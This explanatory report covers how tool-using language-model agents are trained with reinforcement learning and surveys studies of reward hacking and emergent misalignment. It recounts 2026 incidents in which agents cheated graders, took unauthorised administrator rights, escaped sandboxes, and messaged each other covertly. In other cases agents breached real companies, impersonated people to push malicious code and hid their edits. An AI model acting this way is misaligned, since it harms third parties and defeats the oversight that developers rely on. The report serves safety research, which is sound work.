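# Safety, misuse and bias risks of language model agents trained by reinforcement learning to use tools and run code

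## How agents are trained to use tools and run code

A language model agent is a language model that reasons in text, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this loop until the task ends. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search, a calendar or a program that runs Python code. The model produces only text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and specifies its settings. Software outside the model, called the harness, carries out the request and supplies the model's instructions and the list of tools. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also include memory, permission limits and checking programs in the harness.

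Developers used to train language models mostly to give single replies. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts that earlier work with "agentic" reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to make a series of decisions in a changing environment that it can only partly observe. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numerical settings that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

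### One task, step by step

Suppose a shop owner gives an agent a file of last year's orders and asks which of three regions had the highest average order. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the owner's request into a prompt. The model first reasons in its chain of thought that it should load the file, group the orders by region and average each group. Then it writes a tool call containing a few lines of Python.

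The harness runs the code and adds the output to the prompt. The output is an error message, because the file stores amounts as text with commas as thousands separators. The model writes new code that strips out the commas and gets averages of 412 for North, 388 for South and 898 for West. The West average looks wrong, so the model makes another call to list the largest orders there. One of the 189 orders is for 99,999, evidently a placeholder left in the data. Without it, the West average falls to 371. The model then ends the loop by writing an ordinary message instead of a tool call. It answers that North has the highest average, at 412, and mentions the order it left out.

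*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, the model receives the record so far, including tool outputs, and one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the files it has changed on the user's machine rather than its closing message.

### Training on whole attempts

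An agent can learn from practice to strip out commas after an error, without anyone writing a rule for it. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning, tool calls and results. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, divides this kind of training into three repeating stages: the model produces rollouts, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights. Each programming task for ROME consists of a description, a fixed computing environment, and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the finished code behaves as it should.

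The score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, such as whether code passes its tests. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a search tool and rewarded them for exactly matching the known answer and formatting their output correctly. Another model can grade open-ended work. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a web research agent whose training tasks ranged from questions with known answers to reports that a second model graded against a rubric.

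In shortened notation, the quantity that Yang and colleagues train their models to make as large as possible is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In words, this is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which researchers call the policy. Given any text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. $\theta$ stands for its weights.
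- $x$ is a task from the training set, and $y$ is a rollout that the model produces for it, reading search results along the way.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes its average over tasks and rollouts.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each rollout, take the logarithm of the probability under the model in training divided by the probability under the reference model, then average over the rollouts that the model in training produces. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as they drift apart.
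- $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

The reward term pushes the model towards whatever outputs score well, while the divergence term keeps it close to a reference model that already writes coherent text. If the reference is an instruction-tuned model, which has already been trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones, the divergence term also helps preserve those behaviours.

How firmly the penalty holds the model to the reference model depends on β, which can be very small. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which trained a small model to judge the steps of tool-using agents, set β at 0.01, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference model would produce a certain kind of rollout once in a hundred tries, and training makes the model produce it every time. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, and the penalty is 0.046. If that kind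 of rollout always succeeds and everything else fails, the reward rises by 0.99. The penalty also doesn't depend on what the new behavior does, so a new habit of deleting files is penalized no more than a new habit of writing long comments if both were equally improbable to begin with.

Some developers further loosen the limit on how far training can move a model from its original version. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) penalizes divergence from the model's previous version, which keeps each update small but doesn't limit the total change over many updates. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) states its objective without a divergence term.

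### Four attempts at one bug

A popular algorithm for this training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts of the same task and compares their scores. Each rollout gets an "advantage": its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Imagine an agent that has to repair a function that misreads dates, and four rollouts that go like this:

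| Rollout | What the agent does | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds the faulty line and corrects it | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| B | Deletes a folder of old backups to free disk space, then corrects the line | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| C | Finds the faulty line and rewrites it neatly, but overlooks leap years | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| D | Edits the wrong file | Fail | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B have an advantage of plus one and C and D have an advantage of minus one. The update makes the text of A and B more likely and the text of C and D less likely. The basic method treats all the text in an attempt the same way, so the command that deleted the backups is reinforced as much as the repair that followed it, and C's correct diagnosis becomes less likely along with its mistake about leap years.

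Over thousands of tasks, much of this evens out, because sound diagnosis is more common in rollouts that pass. Training won't make deleting backups more common if it doesn't affect the test results. But if deleting them helps because the disk really was full, training reinforces it, and nothing in the score penalizes it. ROME's developers assign credit more finely, to stretches of interaction that each end in a tool call. This shows more clearly which stretch led to success, though success still means passing the tests.

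The model is trained only on text it generates. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes text returned by tools from the update, which therefore acts on the model's reasoning, calls and answers. A task also contributes nothing to learning if all attempts at it earn the same reward, as *SENTINEL* (2026) notes. If all four rollouts had passed, for example, every advantage would have been zero. Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. ROME's developers used pass rates to cut about 60,000 candidate tasks to about 2,000.

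### What the score leaves out

Rollouts A and B earn the same reward because an outcome reward does not measure the agent's methods or their side effects. An agent that recognised the dates in the tests and returned stored answers for them would also earn a 1. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. Tests can also pass by accident. *Let It Flow* found that a "non-negligible fraction" of the expert demonstrations it gathered for earlier training passed their tests but contained logical errors.

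The score also leaves out effects on people outside the task. If the task is to compile a list of sales contacts, an agent that uses private home addresses scores as well as one that uses a public business register, as long as the list meets the specification. Yang and colleagues argue that search training has this problem because it rewards effective queries regardless of whether they are harmful, and so can work against the refusals that the model learned earlier.

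Designers also add terms to the outcome reward. In *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025), correct formatting supplies a tenth of the reward. *CoRT* (2025) deducts points when every piece of code in a rollout fails to run. *Agent World Model* (2026) ends the rollout immediately with a reward of −1 if a tool call is malformed, on the grounds that outcome rewards alone may not be enough to regulate how an agent uses its tools. All of these terms measure competence. The command that deleted the backups was well formed and ran without error, so it would not have lost any reward under them. A developer can add a penalty for deleting backups, but must first think of that possibility.

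### Why running code matters

Most tools do one thing. A weather tool returns forecasts, and the worst it can do is return a wrong one. A tool that runs code can do anything its computer and account allow, which commonly includes reading and deleting files, contacting other machines, and using passwords or access keys stored on the disk. In the command-line tool definition that Bolin prints, the only required field is the command to run.

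Fu and colleagues argue that code is the right medium between a model and its task because it is executable, inspectable and stateful (its effects persist from one step to the next). A readable record of each command helps safety because people can later find out what the agent did. But a mistake takes effect as soon as the code runs, and its effects persist into later steps.

The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the effects of the code. In the system that trained ROME, each task runs in its own sandbox with its own limits on network access, so an agent that damages its files should not affect those of other tasks. The Python tool in OpenAI's research agent has no internet connection. However, a sandbox confines only what runs inside it. Codex's sandbox applies to the command-line tool that Codex provides, and according to Bolin, tools from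 other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Sandboxing can also make an agent less useful, since an agent that sends email or updates a company's records needs access to the real email account and records.

Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test of Operator, an early agent that used websites by cursor and keyboard, on 100 prompts resembling everyday requests, before the company added safeguards. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. Operator worked through one page at a time, whereas an agent that runs code can use a script to send the wrong email to an entire address book.

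Agents have since become far more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgment lags behind, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. The same report credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, which is about what one would expect from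 training on outcome rewards.

Use has grown faster still. Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* (2026). By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, together had more than 35 million, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). That is only about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

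### Where the harm comes from

OpenAI classified Operator's risks by whether the model, the user or the website was "misaligned". This scheme also works well for agents that run code, with one addition.

An agent can cause harm through actions nobody requested, even when the user means no harm and no outsider interferes. For example, an agent asked to repair a system might delete its backups while trying to fix it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection in such cases, because the request is harmless.

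Harm can also come from a malicious user who uses the agent to cause it. This is misuse, and here refusal does matter. The agent's competence also matters, because a more reliable agent is more useful to such a user.

In an attack known as prompt injection, a hostile third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or a code file for an agent to read. The attacker needs no access to the agent, and the victim is often the user. The attack is possible because the agent's loop puts text from strangers into the same prompt as the user's request.

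Biased treatment of people is an additional risk. OpenAI lists bias as a separate risk for the research agent and notes that heavy reliance on online search may change the model's behaviour. An agent that screens job applications can rank some applicants below equally qualified ones because of the group they belong to, even if it does what its user asked, follows its sandbox's rules and encounters no hostile text.

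## How rewards teach agents to cheat

Training reinforces whatever scored well, so it can teach an agent to cheat just as it can teach it to recover from an error message. This cheating, called reward hacking, is possible whenever a flaw in the task lets an agent earn the reward without doing the intended work. Such flaws are common because designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, such as passing a set of tests. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an imperfect proxy becomes unreliable under strong optimization.

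### From a lucky shortcut to a habit

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a program that calculates postage under a complicated tariff. The tests check ten parcels, and their correct prices are in a file that the agent can read. An honest attempt passes 20% of the time. A program that only looks up the ten stored prices passes 90% of the time, failing when the agent copies a price wrongly. At the start of training, the agent takes this shortcut in 1% of attempts.

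With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the shortcut is worth 0.9 on average and honest work 0.2. Under GRPO, the average advantages in a large group would be as follows:

| Share of attempts that take the shortcut | Average score | Advantage of the shortcut | Advantage of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21 | +1.71 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 0.27 | +1.42 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0.55 | +0.70 | −0.70 |
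| 90% | 0.83 | +0.19 | −1.68 |

At first, training hardly discourages honest attempts, but it strongly reinforces every shortcut. As shortcuts spread, the average score rises, and honest attempts fall further below it even though they pass as often as before. The developer sees the score climb from about 0.2 towards 0.9 and might conclude that the agent has learned the tariff, but the program contains prices for only ten parcels.

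Models usually get better at solving tasks honestly during training too, and training would start to favor honest attempts if they passed more than 90% of the time. The worst case is a task with no honest solution, because every honest attempt fails and the model learns from the task only when an attempt cheats successfully.

An agent has to take the shortcut at least once before training can reinforce it. If it does so in 1% of attempts, and training samples attempts in groups of eight, about 8% of groups will contain the shortcut. Over thousands of tasks, that is enough for training to reinforce it. Rarer shortcuts may never appear in a small run. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, reports a failure to produce high rates of cheating in any training run that was feasible to study.

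Whether a model learns to cheat also depends on what it already knows. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, even though it also asked the models not to use them. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes only from synthetic documents earlier in training, and only two of the four then learned to cheat.

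The divergence penalty does little to stop this at common settings. Suppose that training can change only how often the model takes the shortcut. The objective is then highest when the share of shortcuts, $p$, satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\;e^{(0.9-0.2)/\beta}$$

Here $q$ is the share of attempts in which the reference model takes the shortcut, 0.01 in the example, and β again sets the penalty for drifting from that model. With β at 0.1, the trained model takes the shortcut in about 92% of attempts, and with β at 0.01, it almost always does. Keeping the share near 4% would take a β of about 0.5, which would also hold back honest improvement. Golechha and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 in the runs with described loopholes, and the models learned to cheat with most of these values.

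A prohibition in the prompt lowers $q$, the initial probability of the shortcut. If it makes the shortcut a hundred times rarer at the start of training, the agent takes longer to discover it, but when β is small, the agent ends up using it almost as often. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models trained on code, where prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

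### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to cheat on a test that included apparently unsolvable tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those models' training. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a search through millions of rollouts, including their chains of thought, for earlier signs of the same behaviour.

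One training task required an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. The agent could send inputs to the hidden program and compare the outputs with its own. The agent obtained the original and submitted an exact copy instead of working out the program from its behaviour. The grader gave it a positive reward, and training reinforced what it had done.

In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and set the post's "updated" time to a particular value. The site's interface had no way to set that time. The agent took administrator rights that the task had not given it, changed the time and again earned a positive reward. Unlike in the case of the copied library, the result was what the instruction asked for, and only the method was not allowed.

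These cases were part of wider trends. OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The cheating was usually mild, with agents finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Out-of-bounds probing, in which an agent explores and exploits parts of its computing environment it was not meant to use, also rose over the part of one run that OpenAI charted. It was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. OpenAI tries to repair tasks with these faults, but says the scale of its training and unstable infrastructure make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended.

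OpenAI also looked for unauthorised messages between agents. During the run it examined, the overall rate of these messages stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

### Whether the reward was the cause

Reinforcement would produce trends like these, but so could other changes during training. A more capable model finds loopholes that an earlier version missed, so cheating can rise even if the model is no more inclined to cheat. The mix of tasks may also change, and longer rollouts leave more time to look for loopholes. The two individual cases are stronger evidence in one respect, because OpenAI could see that the reward was positive, but they don't show how much of the later rise came from rewarding such episodes.

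The findings also rest on OpenAI's own review. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to study the July incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the earlier episodes from training were outside their scope and that they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

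In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI isolated the effect of the reward by training two copies of a model from the company's o3-mini family on the same tasks and changing only the grader. One grader failed to notice when the model tampered with the unit tests, and the other was stricter. By the end of training, the model with the weak grader cheated about 80% of the time, while the other almost never attempted to cheat. This is good evidence that a flawed reward can cause cheating, although it doesn't establish how much of the rise in OpenAI's 2026 runs had that cause.

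Comparisons between finished models provide weaker evidence. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, while the related model DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this comparison suggestive because it covers one model family and one task design. The survey also asks for details beyond the cheating rate, including the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

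What an agent reads while working can also lead it to cheat, without any change to its weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents built on released models. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that their instructions forbade. When shown an empty record of earlier work, 4 of 68 agents cheated. Adding one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted raised this to 30 of 68.

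Examples from other agents had a larger effect. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An accepted cheat suggests to an agent that cheating is allowed and also shows it a method that works, and Vaid found signs that each mattered.

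This influence weakened when the original conversation was no longer in context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A habit learned in training is more likely to persist across conversations, because it is stored in the model's weights. Vaid's experiments cannot determine where the models' readiness to cheat came from, but earlier reinforcement learning is one possibility.

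Besides particular tricks, training may also teach models reward-seeking, which means adjusting their behaviour to whatever they believe their grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, studied this by training two copies of a model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy read the reverse.

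The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the first uses it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. In versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, this gap tended to grow as training went on. The gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, for example when completing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.

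The researchers altered the beliefs themselves, so the experiment shows that beliefs about the grader affected behaviour. It is less clear which part of training produced that sensitivity. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Comparing it with a copy trained for just as long on honest tasks would help to separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of more training.

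Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it predicts that good behaviour earns the reward.

### Harm outside the reward

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful acts during training that do not exploit the reward function, which they call implicit training-time risks. For example, a model solves its coding problem but also adds a few lines that falsify the record of its own accuracy. The extra lines do not increase its reward, which depends on the solution.

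The researchers gave models ordinary coding problems, ran the models' code, and rewarded code that passed tests. They also put stories into the standing instructions. In one, a developer named Danny fears he will remain "a nobody" unless the model's recorded score reaches 0.9, and the instructions name the file that holds the score. The researchers used 108 such prompts, divided equally among explicit requests for harm, hints, and background information alone. They ran training separately for each prompt and stopped at the first harmful act or after 20 steps. They looked for damaged or falsified files, exhausted memory and processors, and data sent to outside computers.

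With background information alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful in 74.4% of runs. For the other seven models, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 29.2%. All eight models were small by current standards, with 4 to 14 billion weights.

These are rates per training run, and each run contains many attempts. With the study's batch size of 32, twenty steps make 640 attempts. A model with an independent 1 in 500 chance of adding harmful code on each attempt would add it at least once in about 72% of such runs. The rates therefore do not mean that Llama added harmful code to three quarters of its programs, though even rare cases might be serious, since one deletion can destroy a file.

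Two of the models also worked as agents that had to find the story in a file before solving the problem. With background information alone, their rates rose from 3.3% to 84.2% and from 5.8% to 69.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents are more easily influenced by what they find in their environment. The set-up may have contributed, because the file's name marked it as an important message and the prompt told the agents to consider everything they found.

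The study offers little evidence that the code reward caused the harm. The researchers tracked Llama for 60 steps in a case where the instructions explicitly asked it to leak data. With only the code reward, the share of harmful attempts quickly fell to a low level, because the model tended to write harmful code instead of a solution and so failed the tests. The share rose when they added a reward for following instructions, but that reward was highest for code that carried out the hidden instruction, so it directly rewarded the leak. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model able to solve the task and leak the data at the same time would avoid the penalty for failing the tests.

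### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

Cheating on coding tests becomes a more serious problem if it leads to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

Wang and colleagues tested the o3-mini model that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time. On their main test, a set of questions that might draw out malicious or illegal advice, it scored 0%, the same as the honest copy. But it was more likely than the honest copy to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that conflicted with a goal such as efficiency. It did no worse than the honest copy on questions about events too recent for the model to know.

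Rewarding harmful content had a broader effect in a separate experiment. Graders rewarded o3-mini for insecure code or for wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance, and the model became misaligned well beyond those subjects. Rewarding a model for misleading people may plausibly teach it something different from rewarding it for fooling a test.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its own training environments went on to more serious misconduct, including sabotage of safety research. Outside groups could not inspect those environments, so Golechha and colleagues built their loophole tasks to test whether the result held elsewhere. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but this did not consistently lead to wider misconduct. In a table of their runs without synthetic documents, the highest average misconduct rate across six tests was 6.4%, in a 32-billion-weight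 model.

One model trained on the synthetic documents reached a misconduct rate of 12.8%, and most of that came from a single scenario. In that scenario, the model acted as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the rules, which it did 65% of the time. As a control, the researchers ran the same training with the loopholes disabled. Misconduct also rose slightly in this model's control, so the effect of cheating is less certain for this model. In one set of runs that combined the documents with prompts describing the loopholes, the largest model's misconduct rate fell.

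A second replication had a clearer result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Misconduct on other evaluations rose as the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model happened not to discover cheating, or when the researchers fixed the loopholes.

The repaired tasks are the better control, because runs that fail to discover cheating may differ in other ways. The effect also depended on how the training prompt described cheating. When the prompt presented it as acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but it misbehaved elsewhere only about as much as models that had never learned to cheat.

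Learning to cheat can therefore lead to broader misalignment, but the extent varies with the model, the training set-up and the tests used. Many of these experiments also told the models about the loopholes, so they are a poor guide to how often the whole sequence occurs in commercial training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), found no such broad misalignment in part of o3's training, but successful cheating was also very rare there.

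### Shortcuts that users want

Removing every shortcut from training would make agents less useful. OpenAI notes that finding hidden efficiencies is often what an intelligent agent should do, "making the boundary difficult to draw during training". Its most common examples of cheating show why. A programmer who wants a bug fixed would be pleased if the agent found a working repair in the project's version history, but the same search defeats the purpose of an exercise meant to teach the agent to repair bugs itself.

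Whether an agent has cheated depends on what the person setting the task wants and permits, and neither appears in the finished code. The copied library could be a good result for someone who owned the original and needed a duplicate. The altered time on the post is easier to judge, because the agent took rights that nobody had given it, but a site administrator could have made the same change legitimately.

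Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it cheated. Thaman found that agents gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. One model in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* could still identify the tricks as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

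Honest work can also look like cheating. EleutherAI counted solutions that passed a weak set of tests but failed a stronger one. Many were sincere attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed. An outcome reward reinforces these buggy solutions too, so a model can learn to write faulty code without trying to cheat.

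## When agents act outside their permitted environment

An agent that looks for shortcuts may find them on other people's computers. Three AI developers and one government institute have described agents doing this during training or testing. Some agents reached the internet by breaking out of a closed environment, while others used a connection that their testers had left open by mistake or had granted for a narrower purpose.

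### Unexplained traffic from ROME

Alibaba trained its agent model, ROME, in sandboxes that limited its network access. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal machines and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* reports that the developers first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs, they compared the alert times with their training records. The alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the connections itself.

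In one episode the agent opened a remote-access channel to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud. It also used processors reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency. No task prompt had asked for these actions, and the tasks did not require them. The developers describe only harms to themselves, namely lost computing power, higher bills and possible legal trouble.

The matching times are good evidence that the agent was responsible, but they don't show why it acted this way. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning. But mining coins earns no outcome reward, and in describing the episodes the developers don't report how many there were or how they scored.

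### A break-out at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must produce a working attack on it. The agent proves its success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in closed sandboxes, where agents could fetch software packages from an internal store but could not browse the internet. Each agent had to work alone. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability.

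The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The research model did most of the damage.

On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package store to reach the internet. They also used the store as a message board. Within days they found access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used these keys and further flaws to break into the company's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal systems. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

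The agents gained nothing by acting outside their permitted environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already worked out the correct flag from public code. They had also read that the test checks whether an agent found its flag by the intended route, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not include.

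Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of suspicious activity on its own systems, and the next day its investigators linked that activity to the intrusion. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish the details and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

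OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June its security staff traced a scan of the internal network to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the package store. OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of the store. It rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

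### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation, and three organisations were affected in total. The tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a flag. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have internet access, so they did not have to escape from the test environment to reach the outside systems.

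In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after failing to reach the simulated machine. The company's web domain shared a name with the invented target. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fuller account in September, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their software. It expected the fictional company's computers to install the package, but 15 real systems installed it in the roughly one hour before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security firm that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that machine to enter the firm's database. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and then compromised an application belonging to the third victim,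 also a company. The model stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In August, Anthropic found a case its first search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity.

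### Access granted by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It too had switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

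A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and posed as them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

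The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

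AISI stresses that no agent escaped or tried to escape its sandbox, and the institute's other systems stayed safe. But users of the open-source project could still have been harmed if its maintainer had been less careful.

| Case | Internet access | First detected by | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Restricted | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Alerts at the time, cause found later |
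| OpenAI | Closed, but agents broke out | Hugging Face | 5 days from break-in to public disclosure, 9 until OpenAI made the link |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review | About 3 months for the oldest of the first three incidents, 7 for the fourth |
| AISI | Granted for the exercise | AISI's security team | 3 days |

General security monitoring or a search of old records exposed each of the four cases. Nobody was watching the agents' reasoning and actions closely enough to stop any of these cases as it happened.

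### Tasks with no solution

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

This doesn't quite show that the impossibility of a task itself causes agents to leave their permitted environment. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more chances to come across the message board. OpenAI found that participation could rise with the amount of reasoning as well as with difficulty. Agents with far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy accounted for most of the incident.

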